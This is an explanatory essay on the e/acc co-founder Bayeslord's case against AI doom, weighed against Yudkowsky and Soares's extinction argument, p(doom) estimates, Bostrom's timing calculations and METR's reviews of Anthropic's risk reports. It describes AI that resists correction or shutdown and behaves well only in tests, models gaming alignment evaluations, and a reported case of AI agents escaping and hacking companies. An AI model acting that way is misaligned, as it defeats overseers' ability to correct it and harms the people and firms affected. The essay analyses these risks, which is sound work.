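# Bayeslord's case against AI doom

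## Who Bayeslord is and what the argument is about

Bayeslord is the pseudonym of a writer and podcast guest who started effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022 with a few other anonymous users of Twitter (now X). Its supporters want to speed up economic growth and technology, above all AI. The name mocks effective altruism (EA), whose members use evidence and expected-value reasoning to try to do the most good. Part of the EA movement gives priority to the risks of AI.

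Bayeslord disputes the belief, common in that part of EA, that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and much of the reasoning behind it developed on LessWrong, a website for a community of self-described rationalists. Bayeslord argues that nobody can forecast or steer a civilization so far ahead, and that attempts to hold AI back would leave a few people in control of it.

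Bayeslord objects to the forecast of extinction from AI, and to the controls on AI that people want to base on it, but not to safety research as such. In a March 2023 conversation with the musician Grimes, preserved in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc*, Bayeslord saw "nothing wrong with doing alignment work", meaning work to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers or users intend. Bayeslord also praised the AI company Anthropic for its work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

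### How e/acc began

E/acc grew out of conversations in Twitter Spaces, Twitter's live audio rooms, where Bayeslord and a physicist who posted as Beff Jezos were regulars. In the notes in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Bayeslord remembers five or ten people, maybe twenty, talking at three or four in the morning. The group spent a month or two riffing, by this account, and put into words beliefs they thought many people in tech already held. The dates are a little uncertain. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account of the movement by Nadia Asparouhova, puts the first sessions in the early days of the Covid pandemic, but Bayeslord said in March 2023 that they had begun about a year before.

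The two founders also give different reasons for starting. Jezos, whose real name is Guillaume Verdon, spoke of friends at big tech companies who had grown depressed about the future and ashamed of their work, and he wanted an ideology that would make heroes of engineers. Bayeslord's initial worry was about governments, and only indirectly about machines. It began with "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what it would take to survive if some future invention made mass destruction easy. Bayeslord summarized the answer, warning that the paraphrase was loose, as a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government. Bostrom discusses what stability might require but stops short of recommending it outright. The pandemic made such a regime seem more realistic to Bayeslord, as did the rise of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire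 and EA donor who was then putting money into American politics.

Nobody in the group claims sole credit for the movement. Someone posted notes on Substack from a 2 a.m. session with five listeners, and the response shocked the speakers. Verdon thinks an account he calls Zesty came up with the movement's name. A May 2022 newsletter carried four pseudonyms, including Bayeslord, and Verdon announced the movement on Twitter that month in a post he has since admitted was a bit of a "shitpost".

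That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the ideas as bullet points in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the closest thing e/acc has to a founding text. They start from the thermodynamics of living things, treat capitalism as a form of intelligence that finds uses for resources, and conclude that free experimentation works better than top-down control.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also contains a short list of replies to "AGI alarmists". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what a human mind can do. One reply is that higher forms of intelligence will win out statistically. Another compares attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Earth is at the center of the universe. Someone who fears that machines will replace people could accept both points and become more afraid. None of the replies addresses whether engineers can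 control what they build. The text attributes the wish to leave biology behind only to "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)", so Bayeslord may not share it.

For some months this remained a joke among people in tech. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the argument over AI reached the public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed at the start, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. E/acc gave people who disliked this mood a label. The investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in their profiles. By December the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had warned against the movement's attitude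 at a defense conference, and Forbes had published Verdon's name against his will. Many of the new supporters did not work on AI. The New Atlantis explains their enthusiasm as a reaction to years of public hostility toward the tech industry, so the movement's growth may overstate how many people the arguments about AI persuaded.

### The argument for extinction

In the conversation with Grimes, Bayeslord gave a version of Yudkowsky's message. AI will take the universe apart and turn it into something repetitive and unconscious; it will outdo humans on every dimension; there is no hope, so try to die with dignity. As a paraphrase this is hostile, and it is nearly all conclusion. The reasoning is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky published in 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The "it" of the title is superintelligence, a machine better than any human at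 almost every kind of thinking. Reduced to premises, the argument runs:

1. Training does not reliably fix what an AI system ends up pursuing.
2. A system more capable than its makers could resist their attempts to correct it, and would have reason to.
3. The first failure of this kind could be final, since nobody would be in a position to try again.

The first premise rests on how developers make modern AI. They adjust billions of numbers, step by step, until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Because the score depends only on the outputs, many different inner drives could score equally well in training but lead to different behavior in situations the system never met there. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with natural selection, which favored whatever helped humans pass on their genes. Sweet foods tended to be high in energy, so humans evolved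 a taste for sweetness. Much later, they invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only the selection pressure would have had trouble predicting that.

The second premise can hold even if the machine hates no one and isn't conscious. Whatever a system's goals are, it will probably achieve less of them if someone switches it off or rewrites them, so a system that plans well will tend to avoid both. It might behave perfectly in tests for that reason. It would also have uses for the energy, materials and land that people depend on. On this view, humanity dies as a side effect of the system pursuing its goals.

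As for the third, engineers normally learn from accidents. When a bridge falls, they study the wreck and build the next one better. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence instead to a space probe, which nobody can reach for repairs after launch. Developers can test weaker systems, but they cannot safely test one that is able to overpower them, and the methods that worked on weaker systems may not work on it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict human extinction without claiming to know how it would happen, much as a novice can predict losing to a chess engine without predicting its moves. They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they call for an international halt.

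Each premise is open to a different objection. The first depends on how well training shapes a system's goals, which experiments can partly settle. The second assumes a system that pursues aims over long periods, which a program answering one request after another need not do. The third requires one system, or several acting together, to be far more capable than everything that might stop it, including other AI systems. Refuting any one premise is enough to reject the certainty in the book's title, but a critic who only makes each one somewhat doubtful still has a sizable risk to deal with.

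People in the field express that risk as p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The phrase began as shorthand among rationalists and AI researchers and became widely known in 2023. In a survey that year, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the probability of extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within a hundred years.

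Individual estimates cover nearly the whole scale. Yudkowsky's is above 95%. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, assuming someone creates superintelligence. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson estimated 5 to 50% the same autumn, depending on what counts as doom. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said less than 0.01% in 2024, and Andreessen said zero.

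These figures are hard to compare. Some cover ten years and others a century, only some assume superintelligence is built, and "doom" can mean that everyone dies or just that humans permanently lose control. The spread still matters for judging Bayeslord, who usually argues against people with the highest estimates. A good argument against a 95% estimate may leave a 10% estimate unaffected, and a 10% chance of everyone dying would be enough to make most people want drastic precautions.

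### What Bayeslord has put on record

No single text sets out Bayeslord's case. The fullest statements come from two Spaces in March 2023, one with Andreessen and one with Grimes. Verdon and Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, spoke in both. The only written record is a listener's notes on diyhpl.us, so the wording is approximate, and some speakers appear only as question marks. Where Verdon mentions the "shoggoth", a Lovecraft monster that had become a popular cartoon of language models, the notes have "shibboleth". A little later, Grimes replies "I don't think so either" to a remark that is missing.

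Readers also tend to attribute other people's statements to Bayeslord. Verdon used the phrase "mind virus", Andreessen compared writers on AI safety to Lenin in exile, and Masad asked whether any rationalist had ever made something useful. They were all on the same side in a friendly group conversation. Bayeslord did not object, but silence in that setting is weak evidence of agreement.

The podcasts have a similar problem. In Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), Bayeslord and Verdon talked for more than two hours with Nathan Labenz and two others about questions including whether humans are now in the position Neanderthals once were. The published outline lists topics and times but not who took which side. Bayeslord appeared on the show again in 2024, with Asparouhova, to explain the movement's philosophy in *What does E/acc stand for?* That episode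 runs more than 87 minutes, and its chapter "Future of AI and Potential Risks" lasts two minutes.

Bayeslord has published less in writing. The episode's notes refer to "The Ethos of the Divine Age", an essay in the online magazine Pirate Wires, and credit it once to Bayeslord alone and once to Bayeslord and Asparouhova. Bayeslord's Substack had only five issues when Reletter, a newsletter directory, listed it on its *bayeslore* page. The 2025 posts include one on keeping AI development open and one against nativism, and an older post is about meditation. The rest is posts on X, which are mostly short and run into 2026.

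Bayeslord has explained why there is so little. The founders were busy, Bayeslord told Andreessen, and did not want to spend their time on "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals" of every point. They would publish the principles and trust the right people to understand. Bayeslord said that being hard to pin down also "helped minimize the attack surface area", and that the idea spread before critics could work out how to attack it. By this account the founders did not plan this advantage, but once they noticed it, they had little reason to give it up.

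Masad offered a better defense of the practice in the Grimes conversation. He said that people worried about AI risk are very good at producing enormous amounts of writing, and that by the time newcomers have worked through it, they can think only in its terms. He has a point, because anyone who rebuts LessWrong's arguments one at a time has already accepted LessWrong's way of dividing up the question, which an outsider may have good reasons to reject.

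Bayeslord doesn't say in either of the March 2023 conversations which of the three premises is false, or what evidence would change the verdict, which makes it hard to tell whether Bayeslord is right. Some remarks suggest an answer. Bayeslord's remarks about complexity seem to count against long-range forecasts in general. The proposal to spread AI capabilities widely seems most relevant to the third premise, because it would narrow the gap between any one system and the rest of the world. But readers have to infer these connections, and Bayeslord can always reply that they inferred wrongly.

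This has hurt Bayeslord too. Grimes came to the conversation with the impression, from tweets and frightened acquaintances, that e/acc wanted to build AGI without caring how it worked. Bayeslord answered, "I've said this so many times in so many spaces", and explained again that alignment work was fine. Asparouhova quotes a post in which Bayeslord demands an end to tweets claiming otherwise. A page or two of plain prose in 2022 might have prevented much of this confusion.

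## Why Bayeslord distrusts forecasts of doom

In the March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, Bayeslord complained about people who think they can write rules that will keep civilization safe far into the future. Bayeslord said civilization is too complicated for that. Planning for tomorrow or next week might work, but "over thousands or millions of years? It's laughable", according to the notes on diyhpl.us. The rules would have side effects, which would have side effects of their own, and civilization could end up fragile and stuck in a very bad state for some time.

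Bayeslord added that such planning doesn't work out mathematically, but didn't show the calculation. As an illustration, suppose a plan works only if ten predictions come true, and each has a 90% chance of coming true if the earlier ones did. The chance that all ten come true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty predictions, it drops to about 12%. Few people are right 90% of the time about politics or technology decades ahead, so a plan for the next thousand years is much less likely to work than either of these.

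In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and Bayeslord add that officials tend to consider only the first one or two rounds of consequences, and that they never see the whole system because information degrades on its way up a hierarchy. Jezos and Bayeslord argue that total surveillance wouldn't fix this, since people can steer civilization only with models they understand, and it is too chaotic for any such model to be good enough.

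Chaos doesn't make everything unpredictable, though. We can predict that January in Boston will be colder than July, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next January. People who expect extinction think their forecast is like the one about temperature. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), rests on four claims: AI will not stop at human level, superintelligence will very likely have goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, and that would be lethal. None of these depends on a plan for the next thousand years. Bensinger and colleagues would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still twenty years away.

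Bayeslord could fairly ask for the same multiplication here. If each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four are true about 66% of the time; at 70% each, the figure is 24%. That is a decent objection to Yudkowsky's 95%, though not to the lower estimates. But if survival depends on ten separate things going right, each with a 90% chance, the chance of disaster is 65%. People who expect doom tend to think survival requires many conditions to hold, while their critics think doom does. The fact that many predictions are unlikely to all come true does not settle which side is right.

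The same uncertainty also weakens any confidence that acceleration will end well. If nobody can foresee the third-order effects of a regulation, nobody can foresee those of a superintelligence either. Supporters of e/acc reply that they have no master plan and only trust people and markets to adapt as they go. Jezos and Bayeslord write of "having faith" in that process. But people and markets adapt by learning from mistakes that somebody survives. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone would survive the first serious mistake with superintelligence, and complexity gives no reason to think they are wrong.

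Bayeslord's argument is stronger against MIRI's remedy than against its forecast of extinction. MIRI wants an international halt, which governments would have to enforce on each other and on their own companies until superintelligence could be made safe. That would mean steering civilization over a long period, so someone could accept the whole extinction argument and still doubt, on Bayeslord's grounds, that the halt would go as its designers intend.

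The dates in forecasts of AI disaster have also moved much closer since 2023. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reported with some exasperation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Everybody will know by the end of 2027 whether he was right, so the objection about thousands or millions of years doesn't apply to a claim like that.

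### Bankman-Fried's bet

Bayeslord's second complaint was about gambling. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had collapsed four months before the conversation with Andreessen, and Bayeslord called Bankman-Fried "the embodiment of the decision theoretic fallacy" central to EA thinking. Decision theory is the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Its standard method, which EA also uses, is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and pick the action with the highest total, called its expected value. Bayeslord never defined the fallacy, but described it as the hubris of planning hard for the long term and betting on low-probability events.

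Bankman-Fried had given critics of expected-value reasoning an unusually clear example. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would keep playing an imaginary game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would, with some caveats. One round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 times the stake, so a person who looks only at expected value should accept. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

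| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Size of the prize if it is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 times the stake | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 times | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 times | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million times | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the player has gained 22% on average. But the player loses everything in about 839 cases out of 840, and the average is positive only because the prize in the remaining case is enormous. Although a single round is close to a coin toss, winning all ten is a low-probability event.

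The trouble comes from staking everything over and over, not from using probabilities. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should bet to make a fortune grow fastest over many rounds. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the same odds Bankman-Fried used, the answer is 2% of the fortune each time, and a gambler who bets that much almost never goes broke.

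Molly White, a critic of the tech industry, made a related charge in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. She argued that once people reduce ethics to maximizing an expected total, they can justify nearly anything, including massive fraud, by pointing to the good they might do with the money. She made the same charge against e/acc, whose central belief, she said, is that a hypothetical upside is large enough to outweigh the risks. Her description is unfriendly but hard to dismiss, since people who want to press ahead because superintelligence might cure every disease are also letting a very large possible benefit dominate the calculation.

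Bayeslord's complaint mostly fails to answer fears about AI. It does apply to one argument found in parts of EA, that even a minuscule reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost anything else because trillions of people might live in the future. But Bensinger and colleagues call extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with present methods. Henry (2026) notes in *Whatever the Odds* that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Critics think the survey's questions tilted toward alarm. Even so, a risk of that size matters even if we don't count trillions of future people.

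Bankman-Fried's example also counts against racing ahead. According to Bayeslord, he went wrong by treating ruin as just another entry in the sum. Someone who learns that lesson should be wary of any technology that might ruin everyone. Bayeslord understands how such risks build up. When Andreessen asked what might make the dispute over AI turn violent, Bayeslord talked about "summing a small probability over time" and thought an attack would happen eventually, but didn't guess how soon. A 2% risk each year adds up to about even odds over 35 years. A small yearly risk of catastrophe from AI would build up in the same way, which is a reason for caution unless standing still is just as dangerous, as e/acc maintains.

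### The physics in the founding text

Jezos and Bayeslord also make an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's planning. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Life is good at this, which is why it spreads, and intelligence helps life find more energy. They conclude that higher forms of intelligence will do better still, and that conscious ones will beat unconscious ones.

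Much of this may be Verdon's, since he is the physicist of the pair. But Bayeslord has endorsed at least the outline, telling Andreessen that acceleration is "baked into how the universe operates".

Some of the physics is solid. Jezos and Bayeslord cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which runs together the names of several results. The relevant one is a theorem that Gavin Crooks proved in 1999, building on work by Christopher Jarzynski. It concerns a small system, such as a single molecule, that somebody pushes from one state to another:

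P(forward, W) / P(reverse, −W) = e^((W − ΔF) / kT)

The left side compares the probability that the push takes work W with the probability of getting the same work back when the process runs in reverse. On the right, ΔF is the change in the system's free energy, T is the temperature and k is a constant. W − ΔF is the energy the process wastes as heat. If the waste is 10 times kT, the forward process is e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely than its reverse. Experimenters have confirmed the theorem by unfolding and refolding single RNA molecules.

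In the 2010s the physicist Jeremy England extended this reasoning toward biology. He proposed that matter with an outside source of energy, such as sunlight, can drift into arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well. He called this dissipative adaptation, the term Jezos and Bayeslord use. It is a serious hypothesis about how some lifelike behavior might begin.

The founders then claim much more than the physics shows. Crooks compared a process with its own reverse, which gives a precise account of why eggs break but don't unbreak. He did not compare two different futures, such as one with intelligent machines and one without. England's work does compare different outcomes, but their likelihood depends on how stable each arrangement is and how easily the system can reach it, as well as on dissipation. The arrangement that dissipates the most energy therefore isn't necessarily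 the most likely outcome.

Dissipating energy also doesn't require intelligence. A forest fire releases the energy in wood far faster than the animals in the forest do. Intelligence may help a species find energy over long periods. It clearly has on Earth, but that is one planet's history, and neither theorem implies it.

The step to consciousness is weaker still. Jezos and Bayeslord write that there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning minds that act intelligently but experience nothing, because such minds would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. This would answer part of the fear Bayeslord attributed to Yudkowsky, that the universe will be filled with something repetitive and unconscious. But a zombie that behaved exactly like a conscious being would capture exactly as much energy, so the founders' argument requires consciousness to affect what a mind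 can do. It may, since evolution produced it in humans, but engineers don't build AI systems the way evolution built humans, and they might produce the same abilities without consciousness.

White thinks the physics is there to impress technologists, who trust claims more when they sound scientific. She may be right that it appeals to them, but a bad motive wouldn't make the argument false.

Even if the universe favors higher intelligence, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help it do so. The founders of e/acc, Jezos and Bayeslord, make this inference when they say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". In a comment beneath the text, a reader objected by comparing this to a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Even if the doctor were right about the chemistry, you would want another doctor.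 David Hume is usually credited with the point that no set of facts about what is the case shows, by itself, what anyone should do. The founders could answer that life and intelligence are valuable anyway, which they evidently believe. But then that belief supports their conclusion, and the thermodynamics adds at most a claim about what is likely.

Nobody would need to accelerate the process if its outcome were certain. Bayeslord described it as "very durable and robust", but in the same conversation called the supply of chips the most fragile point in the stack and worried that governments would cut it off. So people can evidently change how fast the process moves, and they may also be able to affect what kind of intelligence becomes dominant, which is what alignment researchers are trying to do.

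The largest gap concerns who survives. Jezos and Bayeslord want to preserve "life and intelligence itself" and say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They point out that if every species among our ancestors had feared the new forms branching off from it, humans would never have existed. That is true, but those ancestral species are gone, so the argument, read as a forecast, gives a reason to expect machines to replace humanity. Some defenders of e/acc answer that markets would protect people, because wiping out one's customers and trading partners is wasteful. That protection would last only as long as people had something to offer that machines couldn't get more cheaply without them.

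### Bayeslord and p(doom)

Bayeslord appears never to have published a p(doom) or a detailed rebuttal of the extinction argument. The notes from the two March 2023 conversations and the founding text contain no figure. The outline of the long Moment of Zen debate has a chapter called "Why AI safety is the wrong frame", which suggests an objection to the question more than an answer to it. The podcast audio or a post on X could still contain a figure.

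There are respectable reasons for not giving a p(doom). Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such estimates with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could redo his sums. There are no records of civilizations that built superintelligence, so nobody can check a p(doom) that way. The same person can also give different numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has suggested that governments work with a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%.

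But someone can decline to give a number and still reject Bayeslord's conclusion. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, declined to give one when he spoke in Toronto in 2026. According to Henry, he told the audience that whether they thought the chance was 5%, 50% or 90%, it was plausible enough to prepare for. Doubt about the numbers isn't enough to support Bayeslord's advice to accelerate. That advice makes sense only if the risk is fairly low or slowing down would not reduce it, and both of those claims are forecasts.

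### What evaluators can check

Forecasts about existing models are a better test, because outsiders can compare them with evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the dangers of its own systems. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

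METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the document in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

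Bayeslord can take some comfort that informed outsiders looked at some of the most capable models in the world and did not expect catastrophe from them. But that comfort lasts only while models are too weak to do the worst things, and e/acc wants them stronger as soon as possible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Their makers had not sanctioned this, and the agents may have stopped short of worse damage partly because their abilities were limited.

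In November, with much fuller access to Anthropic's data, METR reached a more qualified verdict on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, partly because training may have taught models only to do well on alignment tests. This is close to Bayeslord's view of how far ahead people can predict. Cotra wants companies to show outsiders their evidence about risk, because otherwise everyone else has to rely on the companies' judgment.

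## Why Bayeslord thinks slowing AI is the greater risk

Anyone who argues that we should go faster because the future is unpredictable must also show that going slower is dangerous. Supporters of e/acc give three reasons to think it is. People die while waiting for benefits AI could bring them. Whoever enforces a slowdown will need a great deal of power, and may keep it. And when companies restrict access to their best models, a criminal who obtains a similar one has a big advantage over everyone still without it. Bayeslord has said the most about power and restricted models. The argument about lives comes mainly from allies, but it is the easiest to quantify.

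### What a delay costs

According to the notes on diyhpl.us, Andreessen argued in the March 2023 conversation that slow progress makes people give up enormous benefits, and that stagnation had been society's main problem for fifty years. "Nailed it," Verdon answered. Bayeslord objected to the burden of proof, complaining that anyone who builds something has to answer for scenarios in which it ends the world, while the people describing those scenarios say that nobody can solve them.

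The theme came back in the debate with Labenz, which Moment of Zen dates to March 11, 2023. The last chapter is titled "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside", and one half an hour earlier is titled "Will we botch AI like we botched nuclear?" The outline lists no speaker for either line. Labenz has since argued for embracing self-driving cars, which can only do one thing, while worrying about more general systems, so he evidently thinks delay has drawbacks.

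The nuclear comparison usually begins with fission, which offered electricity with almost no air pollution. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, many countries made reactors slower and more expensive to build, and burned more coal and gas than they otherwise would have. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, then at NASA and Columbia University, estimated that the reactors countries did build had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. Not building more probably led to more deaths, but people rarely blame regulators for deaths from air pollution.

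That is a fair criticism of reactor policy, and the comparison supports Bayeslord's case if the worst AI failure would be like a reactor accident. Engineers survived Chernobyl and could study what went wrong. But if the worst failure would be like a nuclear war, the comparison weakens the case. Governments have never treated nuclear weapons like power stations. They restrict enriched uranium and send inspectors to look for it, and few people wish these controls had been looser.

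To illustrate roughly how much harm a delay could do, suppose AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, so a one-year delay would lead to about 60 million deaths, or 0.7% of humanity. On average, the delay would save more people alive today than it lost only if it lowered extinction risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 7 points.

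The assumption strongly favors moving quickly, since new treatments need trials and factories. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even for a one-year delay falls to 0.07 percentage points. Even under the original assumption, someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept a year's delay if safety work in that year would remove a fourteenth of the risk, while someone who puts it at 0.5% should refuse, because removing all of the risk would still fall short of the break-even.

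Bostrom (2026) made a more careful calculation of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years of life. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

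This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Most people who want a slowdown want to build it later, once it is safer, so Bostrom also works out the best time to wait:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these waits:

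| Risk at the start | If the risk falls 10% a year | If the risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

Bostrom's calculation overstates the harm of short waits because it spreads deaths evenly over the 40 remaining years, which implies that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year. The real figure is about 0.75%. Putting that into the formula lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to about eleven years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but it would still be years.

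Bostrom recommends getting to AGI quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, so that researchers can study the real system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His argument counts only people already alive, though in a reply that appears to be his, in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't endorse that restriction all things considered. These qualifications did not satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* called the paper an argument for accelerationism and said he found that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

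Restricting the argument to living people changes its conclusion, as Bostrom himself had shown 23 years earlier. If future people count, safety matters more than speed almost regardless of the numbers. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that the stars of our local supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time, so each second's delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

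Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who favors acceleration, thinks this reasoning doesn't carry over to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing behind to settle the stars, but an AI that did so would still exist and could settle them itself. The loss would then be eight billion lives, which is terrible, but faster medical progress might save as many. Barnett would accept a year's delay to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not ten years' delay to cut it by one. Using the 0.7-point break-even leads to the same answer in both cases.

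Barnett's reply works only if the machines' civilization would be worth having. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life, and a galaxy full of machines that felt nothing would surely qualify. Barnett sees no good reason to think computers can't have what matters about minds.

E/acc has to decide whether it matters if machines replace us. Jezos and Bayeslord want intelligence to spread beyond the solar system, and Bostrom's 2003 calculation makes that ambition a reason for caution, unless machines that replaced us would do just as well. Someone who would mind being replaced has a stronger case for speed if it rests on the interests of people alive today. That case depends on how much risk a year of waiting would remove, and Bayeslord has not offered an estimate.

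### Who would enforce a slowdown

When Andreessen complained about a priestly class of intellectuals who wanted to plan civilization from San Francisco or Oxford, Bayeslord added, "You forgot their monopoly on AI." Bayeslord thinks the danger is that the people who decide who may build AI will also be the ones who have it.

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is the source of much of this fear. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines a world in which one person could easily make a nuclear weapon, and argues that civilization could survive this only if states could stop almost every would-be attacker. To show how they might do so, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tracking device and officers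 monitor what it records. He argues that some dangers would also require a world authority able to stop states.

Bostrom's paper discusses the panopticon, preventive policing and global government in Bayeslord's paraphrase, but doesn't recommend them. Bostrom warns that they could help despots, and that if a world government were captured, there might be no rival left to bring about reform. For the near term, he suggests smaller measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials.

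Bayeslord's concern has some basis, though. Bostrom thinks his argument should make people more favorable to such powers. He also considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a black ball might give only hours or days of warning. That plan is unlikely to reassure anyone who distrusts governments.

For now, AI could be controlled without watching everyone. Training a leading model takes huge data centers full of chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could monitor buildings rather than people. But this becomes harder as algorithms improve. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom lists ways a pause might backfire. One is that it lasts until dangerous systems can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can govern them. Others are that AI work shifts into the military and that the control apparatus pushes the world toward totalitarianism,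 a concern close to Bayeslord's own.

In 2023, when Masad asked about regulating GPUs, the chips used to train AI, Bayeslord replied that people had floated this, along with licenses for training models, and called it "a massive risk for the acceleration". Bayeslord later joked about a regulator for matrix multiplication that would leave your algorithm "stuck in phase 3 trials for a billion dollars". Verdon feared that Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, would sell only to organizations that a "priesthood" had approved.

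Three years later the United States has something like a license for releasing models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

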